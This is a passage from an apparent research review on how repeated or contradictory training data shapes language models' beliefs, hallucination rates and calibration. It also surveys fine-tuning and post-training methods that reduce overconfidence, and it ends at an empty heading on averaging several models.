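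Krestnikov originally proposed that models favour truth because it is easier to compress, and that they reject false rules more strongly when those rules take more information to describe. Further tests didn't support this, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim. Whether the model could predict the error mattered more. The experiments tested models of up to 3 billion parameters, almost entirely on maths problems, where a general rule produces the correct answer.

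A person's university or birthday follows no such rule. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half the people had two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as their university. When asked about that fact, the models became less certain in their final layers, as probability shifted towards competing answers. Models trained on the same people without the contradictory biographies kept growing more certain. A reader with no reason to trust one biography over the other should also be uncertain.

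Models that already know a fact can keep giving the true answer after training on false versions of it, but they do so less often as the share of false statements grows. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models on true and false versions of well-established facts, such as whether the capital of France is Paris or Marseille. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% false, they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55%. The models had learned the true answers in their original pretraining, which probably explains why they gave the false answer less than half the time when half the statements were false.

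Churina and colleagues conclude that the models replaced one belief with another instead of becoming less certain. The share of answers that matched neither version stayed fairly stable, and changes were often abrupt. But a model's top answer switches abruptly even when its probabilities change gradually, so this evidence isn't conclusive. The average logit gap between the true and false answers did change with the mixture, favouring the true answer by about 3 to 4 when 10% of the statements were false and the false answer by about 7.3 when all of them were. For a single question, a gap of 7.3 would make the false answer almost 1,500 times as likely as the true one.

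### Repetition in people and in prompts

People also tend to believe repeated statements more, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, they found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, a small effect that varied a lot between studies.

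The most common explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process, and people take this ease, called fluency, as a sign of truth. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, note that fluency and truth often go together in the real world, so the habit isn't unreasonable. They showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and asked for truth ratings a week later. Ratings kept rising with repetition, but the biggest increase came the second time people saw a statement, and each further repeat added less.

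The logit gap in a model also grows more slowly with each training step. But the slowdown comes from the shape of the loss function, so the similar curves aren't evidence of a shared cause.

Several researchers have looked for the illusory truth effect in language models by repeating statements in a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) found the effect in both GPT-3 and 1,000 people. They considered fine-tuning GPT-3 on the statements instead, but thought this would be more like testing people on facts they had learned at school.

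Newer models don't all behave this way. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, had four models act as social media users and scroll through five feeds that all contained the same statement. The models then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were for repeated statements:

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
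|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Only Gemma's results closely resemble the human effect, with the largest increase in truth ratings. Qwen rated repeated statements higher on everything, which suggests a general preference for familiar content. Llama's truth ratings rose very little, and GPT-5-nano's did not change significantly.

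Telling a model to count each source only once isn't a reliable solution, even within a prompt. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources and calculated the exact probability. The instruction brought Claude Haiku 5.5 closer to that probability when each source's reports were copies, but moved it further away when the reports had independent errors, because the extra reports then contained real evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly in the independent case, and their answers got worse too.

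These results don't show how a model will respond to repeated training examples. When reports appear together in a prompt, the model can compare them and may recognise a copy. Fine-tuning usually presents copies in separate steps, often an epoch apart, and the loss counts each one as another example to fit. So a model that discounts copies perfectly in a prompt could still become overconfident when trained on them.

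## Can repeating facts make a model hallucinate less?

Repeating some training facts can make a model produce fewer false statements when it writes freely, but there is little evidence that it makes answers to users' questions more accurate. The best evidence for a benefit comes from *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025), where repeating 5% of a small model's fine-tuning examples reduced its hallucinations by about 40%. The method builds on a theorem about facts that appear only once in the training data.

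### Why rare facts lead to hallucination

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove a lower limit on how often a language model makes certain kinds of false statement. The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday.

The limit depends on the monofact rate, which is the share of statements in the training data whose fact appears exactly once. For example, if the data contain 10 million statements about people's lunches, and 2 million of them give a fact that appears nowhere else, the monofact rate is 20%.

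This rate also estimates how much is missing from the data. If we pick one of the 10 million statements at random, there is a 20% chance that no other statement contains the same fact. So a new statement from the same source should have about a 20% chance of containing a fact that isn't in the data. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

A model that matches its source has to give about 20% of its probability to lunches outside its training data, but it can't tell which of those are real. If there are a million false lunches for every real one, almost every new lunch it describes is false. It therefore hallucinates about 20% of the time. In general:

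hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − distributional miscalibration − small corrections

Distributional miscalibration is the gap between how often a model generates statements and how often they occur in the true distribution. For the lower limit on the hallucination rate to hold with 99% probability, the two corrections are 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods, and 7 divided by the square root of the number of statements. Here they are 0.0003 and 0.002. A model with no distributional miscalibration would hallucinate at least 19.7% of the time. With a miscalibration of 0.05, the limit falls to 14.7%, and with 0.20, the theorem no longer rules out a model that never hallucinates.

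The proof assumes that every training statement is true, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and that the model writes without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate, which shows that the limit cannot be much higher in general.

The limit varies with the kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about lunches contain a fact that appears only once in the training data. A calibrated model would then invent about half of the lunches it describes. Most books and articles appear in many reference lists, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a model to invent titles. When models do invent them, the cause must be something else, such as limited capacity.

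Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model can avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. Under similar assumptions, they show that hallucination depends on how often the model generates statements that are not in its training data. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model generates fewer of these statements. They also point out that this theory counts any statement the source of the training data can produce as a "fact", so a model that repeats its source's mistakes is not hallucinating in this sense.

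### How distributional miscalibration differs from overconfidence

To measure distributional miscalibration, we group the statements that a model generates with equal probability. For each group, we take the absolute difference between how often the model generates statements in the group and how often those statements occur in the true distribution. We then add up these differences and halve the total.

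Distributional calibration concerns how often a model makes a statement, whereas the calibration that ECE measures concerns its confidence in an answer. Suppose one in every million statements gives Einstein's birthday. A distributionally calibrated model that writes freely would also give it about once in a million statements. When a user asks for the date, the same model should give it with nearly 100% confidence, because that confidence reflects how likely the answer is to be right, not how often the subject comes up.

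A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other:

- A model that only recites its training data never hallucinates in free writing. In the lunch example its distributional miscalibration is about 0.20, because it gives no probability to the missing 20%. Its confidence when a user asks a question could be too high, too low or exactly right.
- A model that generates every possible lunch equally often has no distributional miscalibration, yet nearly all its statements are false.

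So even if distributional miscalibration reduces hallucination, overconfidence may not. A rise in ECE after fine-tuning also doesn't show that Kalai and Vempala's limit no longer applies to the model.

The two kinds of calibration are easy to confuse. Kalai and Vempala illustrate their theory with GPT-4's reliability diagrams from before and after post-training, but they note in the caption that the diagrams show calibration on a multiple-choice test, not the kind they study. Miao and Kearns introduce calibration as a match between a model's ratings and the share of statements that are true, then calculate distributional miscalibration instead.

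### Extending the limit to questions

In 2025, Kalai, Vempala and two co-authors at OpenAI published a more general version in *Why language models hallucinate*. This version covers prompts and lets the model answer "I don't know".

The argument compares writing with a simpler task, which is to decide whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test statements are valid and half are random errors. We can turn any language model into a classifier for this task by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. The paper proves that:

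error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classification − (valid responses / erroneous responses) − δ

The last term, δ, is a simpler kind of distributional miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's statements that the classifier accepts and the share of true statements it accepts.

Suppose 20% of the valid statements give birthdays that the model could not have learned. If the classifier rejects them, it is wrong on 20% of the valid half of the test, which is 10% of the whole test. Doubling this gives an error rate of about 20% when the model writes statements itself.

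For arbitrary facts, the paper replaces the monofact rate with the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that appear exactly once in the training data with an answer other than "I don't know", divided by the number of training examples. This version works much better for birthdays. Each true birthday has only 364 false alternatives, so the first correction in the original formula would be 300/364, or 0.82, which makes that limit useless. The new version reduces this correction to 2/364, or 0.005. With a billion training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, a model with a δ of zero would make errors at least 19% of the time.

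Cross-entropy training should keep δ small for the same reason it favours calibration in general. But δ compares probabilities at only one threshold, so it is a weaker test than expected calibration error (ECE). A model can have a small δ even if its confidence is badly wrong away from that threshold.

The paper describes hallucination as inevitable only for base models. A system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but its δ would be large.

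### How copying helps in a simple model

Under the theorem, the limit can be lower if the training data contains fewer facts that appear only once, or if the model departs from the true distribution. Copying training examples lowers it only in the second way. If we duplicated every statement in the lunch data, no fact would appear exactly once, but we would have learned nothing about the missing lunches. The relevant monofact rate would still be 20%, because the Good–Turing estimate works only for independent samples.

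Miao and Kearns first tested both ways on bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it. They trained the models on facts from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the monofact rate by changing how unevenly the facts were repeated in the source. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, hallucination rose from about 0% to about 50%.

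When the monofact rate was high, the hallucination rate stayed well below it. Under Kalai and Vempala's limit, this is possible only if distributional miscalibration is also large, and Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the monofact rate.

They then held the monofact rate fixed and gave extra weight to some of the training facts. An invented example shows why this can help. Suppose a bigram model trains on two statements: "Ada, Ben, *Dawn*" and "Cleo, Ben, *Dusk*", where each lists an actor, a co-star and their film. After "Ben", the model can't remember which actor came first, so it picks either film. Half of its statements are mixed up. Here is what happens when we add copies:

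| Extra copies | "Ada, Ben, *Dawn*" | "Cleo, Ben, *Dusk*" | Mixed-up statements | Distributional miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| One of the first statement | 44% | 11% | 44% | 0.44 |
| Ten of the first statement | 84% | 1% | 15% | 0.49 |
| Ten of each statement | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 |

With ten copies of the first statement, the model makes far fewer mistakes, but mainly because it keeps repeating that statement. It almost never produces the other true statement. Copying both statements equally has no effect, because the copies cancel out when the model turns its counts into probabilities.

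The same thing happened with the film facts, where giving extra weight to 312 statements, about 6% of the training set, halved hallucination in some cases. The benefit disappeared as the extra weight spread to the whole set. Training for more epochs also repeats every example equally, so these results don't support training longer.

### Repetition in fine-tuning

Miao and Kearns next generated 10,000 biographies of invented people, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, subject of study, job title and employer. They sampled training sets from these with monofact rates between 15.5% and 99.8%, then fine-tuned four language models on them, two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2. All four have fewer than a billion parameters.

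The researchers measured errors in two ways. The hallucination rate was the share of false statements when the model wrote freely. Inaccuracy was the share of wrong answers when they gave it a prompt such as "[Name]'s birthday is". Models trained on data with fewer monofacts did better on both.

In the main test of repetition, researchers trained T5-small normally for about two-thirds of the run, on data with a monofact rate of 27.65%. For the final stage, they repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times each. In a set of 10,000 examples, the 500 repeated ones would make up about a third of what the model saw in that stage.

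Hallucination fell by about 40%, while distributional miscalibration rose and stayed high. Inaccuracy dipped slightly, then settled at about its level before the repetition began. In an ordinary run without repetition, inaccuracy kept falling slowly, so repetition left the model less accurate on prompts than normal training would have.

The timing that worked for T5 didn't work for GPT-2:

| Models | Repetition at the start | Repetition at the end | Repetition at both |
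|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small and T5-large | Little or no change in hallucination | Less hallucination | Little or no change |
| GPT-2 medium and large | 8–10% less hallucination | More hallucination | Little or no change |

Repeating facts reduced hallucination much less in GPT-2 than in T5, and repeating examples late in GPT-2's fine-tuning can make hallucination worse. The GPT-2 results are the better guide to most current chat models, which also use a single network that predicts each token from the ones before it. T5 processes its whole input with one part of the network and writes with another.

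Miao and Kearns report that repetition significantly reduced hallucination in six of eight settings. But the statistical test they describe compares miscalibration before and after repetition, not hallucination rates. It shows that repetition changed the models' probabilities, but not that the fall in hallucination was reliable.

### Why repetition might work

Miao and Kearns call their explanation "confidence redistribution". Repetition makes the model assign very high probability to some statements, so it generates them more often. That leaves less probability for uncertain statements, where the model can't distinguish rare facts from plausible falsehoods.

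This fits the bigram results and the fall in hallucination in T5-small. It doesn't explain why late repetition increased hallucination in GPT-2, since repetition should have moved probability towards the repeated statements there too. Miao and Kearns suggest that the two designs absorb repeated examples differently, but they didn't test this.

The explanation also implies that a model that makes fewer new statements will make fewer new true ones. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) studied this in materials science and genetics in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. The correct answers came from data published after the models' knowledge cutoff.

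Models trained on data with more monofacts found more of the correct answers, though the relationship weakened when repeated training increased calibration error. Under the paper's theory, the ratio of discoveries to hallucinations depends on how plausible the new candidates are. If each has a 50% chance of being true, a model can expect one discovery for every hallucination. Suppressing new statements therefore makes sense for invented birthdays, but less so for scientific hypotheses.

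### When miscalibration makes hallucination worse

A larger distributional miscalibration lowers the theoretical minimum for hallucination, but it doesn't necessarily make a model hallucinate less, because a model can also depart from the true distribution by spreading its probability over more falsehoods.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, compared the two kinds of departure. Differentially private training protects sensitive data by limiting how much any single example can change the model. It caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise. A number called ε measures the protection, and a smaller ε means stricter protection.

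A repeat of the bigram experiment used 2,000 true statements out of 25,000 possible ones, each naming a person, a food and a place. The models trained on 200 samples. Copying some of the training facts ten times concentrated probability on statements from the training data, which reduced hallucination modestly. More copying didn't always reduce it further. Adding noise to the model's counts spread probability to combinations that never appeared in the training data, and hallucination rose with the amount of noise.

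Ramesh and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger model. They fine-tuned GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, then asked it to write articles from their titles. Another language model checked each claim against Wikipedia. The table shows the average share of claims that Wikipedia supported:

| Training | Articles about AI | Articles about science |
|---|---|---|
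| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Private fine-tuning lost most or all of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. The privately trained models also spread their probability over more tokens. This suggests that flatter distributions contributed to the errors, although the models having learned fewer facts may also have contributed.

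Private training also raises the number of repetitions a model needs to learn a fact. In a separate test on GPT-2 with invented facts, the ordinary model learned facts that appeared once per epoch over 15 epochs. With private training at ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per epoch. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even after 900 appearances.

### What happens when the user asks the question

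In free writing, a model can hallucinate less by changing the subject. It can't do this when a user asks about a particular person.

Suppose there are 100 people, and a model knows the facts about 60 of them. It writes only true biographies of those 60 and only false ones of the other 40. Repetition then makes it write about familiar people more often, without teaching it anything about the rest:

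| | Before repetition | After repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Free biographies about people it knows | 60% | 76% |
| False free biographies | 40% | 24% |
| Wrong answers when users ask about all 100 people | 40% | 40% |

Repeating facts could reduce hallucination in free writing by 40%, as it did in T5-small, without reducing the number of wrong answers users get when they ask questions. If the model answered 60% of questions correctly and repetition raised its average confidence in its answers from 60% to 70%, it would become overconfident by ten percentage points while hallucinating less in free writing.

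Miao and Kearns' measurements support this distinction. After they began repeating examples, hallucination dropped sharply but inaccuracy on prompts barely changed. They did not measure the gap between confidence and accuracy on those prompts, so their experiment doesn't show whether repetition made the models more overconfident.

OpenAI's version of the theorem leads to the same conclusion. When the question is fixed and the model has never seen the answer, it can avoid an error only by guessing correctly or saying "I don't know". Repeating facts about other people doesn't help it do either.

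Repetition could still help with requests that let the model choose the subject, such as "tell me about an interesting scientist". It can also help when users ask about the repeated facts, because the model recalls them better. But Miao and Kearns warn that a model may bring up those facts too often. They compare this to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features.

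They expect repeating only the monofacts to work better than repeating examples at random, since models already know the common facts. This might improve answers to questions about the repeated facts, but it would also increase memorisation of the rarest items in the data, which are often the most private. The experiments also don't show how repetition affects skills that depend on rules, such as arithmetic, because the training data contained only invented biographies and lists of film facts.

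## Which changes to fine-tuning reduce overconfidence?

Several changes to fine-tuning reduce overconfidence, and some cut expected calibration error (ECE) by more than half. Developers can stop the loss from raising confidence in answers the model already knows, keep the model close to an earlier version of itself, correct its probabilities after training, or average the answers of several models. They can also train the model to state how likely it is to be right. The gains are usually largest on questions that resemble the training data.

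### Skipping answers the model already knows

If repetition is not evidence, one simple rule is to update the weights only when the model doesn't know the training answer well enough. Somers and Kim compared this rule with ordinary fine-tuning, using Llama 3.2 1B (a small model from Meta) and MMLU questions. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more overconfident, while the rule made it more underconfident.

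The rule limits confidence by removing the late training steps, which raise confidence without changing the answer. If "knowing" an answer means giving it a probability above 80%, training on the question in the earlier example with two possible answers would stop after four steps instead of pushing confidence towards 100%.

The same rule can make a calibrated model underconfident. Suppose the model is 90% confident on a group of two-option questions and gets 90% of them right. In ordinary training, the upward push from its right answers cancels the downward push from its wrong ones:

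0.9 × (1 − 0.9) − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Under the conditional rule, training skips the right answers because they are above the threshold, so only the downward push of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 remains. Confidence falls to 80%, where the right answers start to count again, and the model ends up underconfident by ten percentage points. The rule doesn't cause this underconfidence on questions where the model's accuracy is 60%, because confidence can settle at 60% without reaching the threshold. On new questions, confidence should therefore settle near the model's accuracy or the threshold, whichever is lower.

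Somers and Kim also found that the conditional rule spread the model's confidence scores more evenly, which makes them easier to correct afterwards. If a model gives nearly every answer 99% confidence, no later adjustment can separate the good answers from the bad ones. The rule adds little computation because training already computes the probability of the right answer. But developers have to choose the threshold, and the model can't learn anything else from the examples the rule skips, such as the format of a good answer. The experiment covers one small model and one set of questions, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the rule as a general remedy.

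### Penalising confidence in known answers

CogCalib, the method that Wang and colleagues developed after deleting known questions gave mixed results, keeps those questions in training but adds a penalty for high confidence in them:

loss = cross-entropy + I × α × calibration penalty

Here α sets the strength of the penalty, and I is 1 if the model is treated as having already learned the answer, meaning its cross-entropy loss on that example is at or below a threshold, and 0 otherwise. A threshold of 0.22, for example, corresponds to a probability of 80%.

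The threshold changes at regular intervals during training. Each time, the model answers a set of questions from the training data, and the new threshold is the value that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Training starts with a short period in which the model adapts to the answer format, because an unfamiliar format would raise the loss even on facts it knows. The test agreed with slower methods based on repeated sampling about 99% of the time on multiple-choice questions and about 84% of the time on two open-ended datasets.

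Once the model learns a fact that was unknown at the start, that fact counts as known, so the penalty applies to it too. This could limit the late rise in confidence we would expect after a model memorises new facts.

Wang and colleagues tried three penalties, including label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability below 100% for the correct answer. On OpenBookQA, Llama 3 8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.025 with label smoothing, compared with 0.112 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Its accuracy was 85.6% with label smoothing and 84.8% without. The test set has only 500 questions, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.02 by chance. Across the tasks they tested, CogCalib reduced this model's ECE by 57% on average.

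Restricting the penalty to examples with known answers seems to matter. Accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues applied the penalty to every example, or to a random selection as large as the known set. They found that penalising unknown examples interferes with learning the task.

No single penalty worked best everywhere. On OpenBookQA, a penalty on low-entropy predictions gave an ECE of 0.073, much worse than label smoothing. But on MMLU psychology questions, which the model had not trained on, its ECE was 0.095, compared with 0.148 for label smoothing and 0.234 for ordinary SFT. This may be because the penalty lowers confidence more than label smoothing does, which is too much for the training task but closer to right on subjects where the model makes more mistakes. Developers therefore need to know roughly how hard the real questions will be.

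CogCalib adds no computation when the model is in use. During training, it needs a suitable value of α and a set of questions for updating the threshold. Wang and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing can also apply to the whole training set. It takes a small share β of the target probability away from the training token and divides it equally among all the tokens:

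target for the training token = 1 − β + β/V

target for every other token = β/V

With four tokens and a smoothing weight β of 0.1, label smoothing sets the target probabilities to 0.925 for the training token and 0.025 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the model gives exactly these probabilities, which requires a logit gap of ln(0.925/0.025), or about 3.6. With ordinary cross-entropy, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Huang and colleagues prove that the term label smoothing adds to the loss acts approximately as a penalty on the average distance between the highest logit and the others.

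Label smoothing during fine-tuning on the Tulu 3 dataset lowered the calibration error of Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on MMLU, with almost no effect on accuracy. But the benefit was much smaller for the Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters than for the one with 8 billion.

Huang and colleagues argue that models with a large vocabulary and small internal representations can't concentrate their probability enough to become very overconfident, so smoothing has less overconfidence to correct. Other results don't easily fit this explanation. Somers and Kim's 1-billion-parameter model became more overconfident after ordinary fine-tuning, and Gemma 3 4B was the most overconfident model in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' comparison.

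A large vocabulary also weakens the limit that smoothing puts on multiple-choice confidence. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so with β = 0.1 each wrong letter has a target of only 0.0000008. If the model reached its targets exactly, the right letter would have a probability of 90%. But researchers usually rescale the letter probabilities to sum to 1, which would raise it to 99.9997%. Training normally stops long before the model reaches its targets, so smoothing can still slow the growth of the logit gap, but it doesn't cap the rescaled confidence at 90%.

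Even where the cap works, β doesn't depend on how often the model is right. A value of 0.1 suits a model that is wrong about 10% of the time but is too small for one that is wrong 30% of the time.

The main practical drawback of smoothing is memory use, because it requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a batch of 8,192 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, this is about a billion numbers, or 4 gigabytes at four bytes each. Some training software saves memory by never storing all these probabilities at once, but it often doesn't support smoothing. Huang and colleagues wrote their own software to solve this problem.

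MCML (2025), a German machine learning centre, describes a newer method called IB-EDL, which filters the information that reaches the model's prediction and penalises confidence based on irrelevant details. In tests on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, it reduced overconfidence by about 70% compared with normal fine-tuning.

### Shorter training and smaller steps

The simplest way to limit overconfidence is to train for fewer epochs. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to when to stop, because it can stay the same while calibration gets worse, as in Ruan and colleagues' maths experiment. Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues (2025), in *C-LoRA*, hold back 20% of the training data and choose the stopping point with a score that combines accuracy and calibration. Holding back data leaves less for training.

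Lowering the learning rate also limits how much the model changes, but the model may then learn too little. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 4B facts about 200 invented authors. The model's accuracy on questions about the invented authors rose from 53.5% to 83.5% with ordinary SFT, but only to 65.8% with a small learning rate.

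Their method, FINCH, lowers the learning rate only while the loss is high. They prove that the damage a training step can do to older abilities is limited by roughly the learning rate times the square root of the loss. To keep this limit constant, FINCH sets:

learning rate = κ / √loss

The constant κ sets the overall step size. A batch with a loss of 4 gets a quarter of the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 0.25. In practice, the method uses a running average of recent losses and caps the learning rate.

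Prashant and colleagues measured how training on the invented authors affected answers to TruthfulQA, the questions about common misconceptions. They also asked the model for its confidence from 0 to 100 and calculated the Brier score, where an increase is bad:

| Method | Accuracy on the new facts | Change in TruthfulQA accuracy | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5% | −13.9 points | +0.147 |
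| LoRA | 82.3% | −16.4 points | +0.149 |
| Penalty for moving away from the original weights | 83.5% | −12.0 points | +0.136 |
| Ignoring high-loss tokens | 53.8% | −0.7 points | +0.019 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | −2.6 points | +0.091 |

FINCH kept most of the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA while teaching it the new facts. Ignoring high-loss tokens worsened the Brier score less, but the model learned almost nothing. LoRA gave no protection, although it had limited the harm to calibration in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

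The Brier score rises when a model makes more mistakes and when its confidence fits its answers less well. If the model stated 90% confidence in every answer before and after training, the 13.9-point fall in accuracy with ordinary SFT would raise the score by 0.111, and the 2.6-point fall with FINCH would raise it by 0.021. Mistakes would then explain most of the increase with ordinary SFT but less than a quarter of the increase with FINCH. FINCH may therefore have helped mainly by preserving accuracy, with little benefit to the model's stated confidence.

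The schedule could even raise confidence faster late in training, when the loss is low and the learning rate is high. In the two-answer example, the logit gap eventually grows like ln t with a constant learning rate. If the learning rate rose according to the formula, with no ceiling, the gap would grow like 2 ln t. The ceiling prevents this faster growth from continuing indefinitely.

### Staying close to an earlier version of the model

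Self-distillation compares the model's predictions with those of an earlier, frozen copy during training and penalises the difference. Kaplan and colleagues first trained a model for one epoch on facts it already knew, so that it learned the question format. They then froze a copy and continued training on both known and unknown facts with this loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × divergence from the frozen copy

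The second term is a KL divergence that could limit confidence, and λ sets its strength. Suppose λ is 1, the training answer is A, and the frozen copy gives A a probability of 60%. In the simplest version of the penalty, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 80%, the average of 100% and 60%. Self-distillation lowers the target more when the frozen copy gave the training answer a lower probability, whereas label smoothing lowers it by the same amount for every question. If the frozen copy was already overconfident, the new model will tend to be overconfident too.

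Self-distillation cut the loss of accuracy on known facts outside the training set from about 15 percentage points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did with ordinary SFT. Kaplan and colleagues also tried LoRA, weight decay and penalties on changes to the weights, but none worked nearly as well.

The benefit carried over to 15,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained model's responses, along with the fall in accuracy on known facts:

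| Training | Responses preferred | Fall in factual accuracy from its peak |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 1.7 points |
| Training only the attention layers | 47.2% | 0.9 points |

Training only the attention layers preserves the facts a model already knows by preventing it from learning new ones. This suits developers who want to change a model's style but not its knowledge.

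Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence. Preventing a 15-point fall in accuracy would prevent 15 points of overconfidence if the model's confidence otherwise stayed the same, but nobody has checked this in their experiment. Self-distillation also takes more memory and computing time, because the frozen copy has to process each training example too. For models that have had reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues propose a further round of SFT with self-distillation, which makes the models' confidence reliable again.

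Developers who have already finished training can merge the model with its base version instead. In the simplest form, they take a weighted average of each pair of weights:

merged weight = (1 − λ) × base weight + λ × fine-tuned weight

In this formula, λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026) merged the base and instruct versions of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, mostly using a variant of the formula that interpolates along a curve.

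The instruct versions were badly overconfident. For Gemma 3 27B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, post-training had raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.04 to 0.48, while accuracy fell from 49.4% to 47.8%. Merging the base and instruct models recovered much of the lost calibration, and the merged model was sometimes more accurate than either original. With λ = 0.9, the merged Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.0% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, about the same as the instruct model's 50.7%, but ECE fell from 0.198 to 0.074. With λ = 0.7, ECE on the GPQA science questions fell from 0.320 to 0.065, and accuracy was 33.0%, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the instruct model.

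The gains in accuracy are less certain than the gains in calibration. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, and choosing the best λ for each test makes the results look better than a developer who had to choose λ in advance could expect. However, Hu and colleagues found that larger models were less sensitive to the exact value of λ, and that λ = 0.5 worked well across tests.

Prashant and colleagues found that weight interpolation had the opposite effect, raising the Brier score by 0.175, more than any other method they tried. They chose settings for accuracy on the new facts, which favours staying close to the fine-tuned model, whereas Hu and colleagues looked for a balance. Prashant and colleagues also interpolated a model trained on one narrow set of facts rather than a general instruct model.

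Merging needs no further training and can run without a graphics processor, but it requires access to both sets of weights. Merging also undoes some of the gains from post-training. As λ fell, the merged models followed instructions less well and produced more toxic outputs. Hu and colleagues warn that any merged model needs thorough safety testing before use.

### Correcting confidence after training

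Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax, without changing the model's weights. Suppose the logits of two possible answers differ by 4, which gives the higher one a confidence of 98%. With T = 2, the difference falls to 2 and the confidence to 88%. The same answer still ranks first, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose T using held-out questions with known answers.

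Temperature scaling takes little compute, but it often leaves much of the calibration error. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, it lowered ECE on OpenBookQA only from 0.112 to 0.099. This gain is surprisingly small, because a high enough temperature can always bring average confidence down to average accuracy. The way they chose the temperature may partly explain this. When they applied the same temperature to MMLU psychology questions, ECE fell from 0.234 to 0.213. A temperature that suits one set of questions can be too low for another on which the model makes more mistakes.

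Temperature scaling also can't correct a preference for the wrong label. Suppose only 40% of the film reviews that a model rates as 60% likely to be positive are positive. Dividing the logits by a temperature can move the 60% towards 50% or 100%, but never below 50%. An affine correction, which multiplies the logits by one number and adds a separate number for each label, can bring it down to 40%.

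*Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks* (Estienne, Vera and colleagues, 2026) compared these corrections on tasks such as identifying the sentiment of a text or the category of a news story, focusing on cases with little labelled data. Temperature scaling was often ineffective, while the affine correction did significantly better and sometimes came close to SFT. SFT greatly improved the models' decisions, but overfitting made their probabilities worse than they could have been.

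Fitting the correction on the same examples used for SFT gave no improvement. We would expect this if the model has memorised those examples, because its high confidence in them then looks justified. Setting aside some examples for the correction avoids this problem but leaves fewer for SFT. Estienne and colleagues therefore developed a three-stage procedure that combines the two and gave better probabilities and fewer errors than either method alone.

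The paper measured the quality of the probabilities with cross-entropy instead of expected calibration error (ECE), because ECE can improve while the probabilities become less useful. It cites earlier results on trivia questions, where the methods with the best ECE had worse Brier scores than the uncorrected model.

### Averaging over several models

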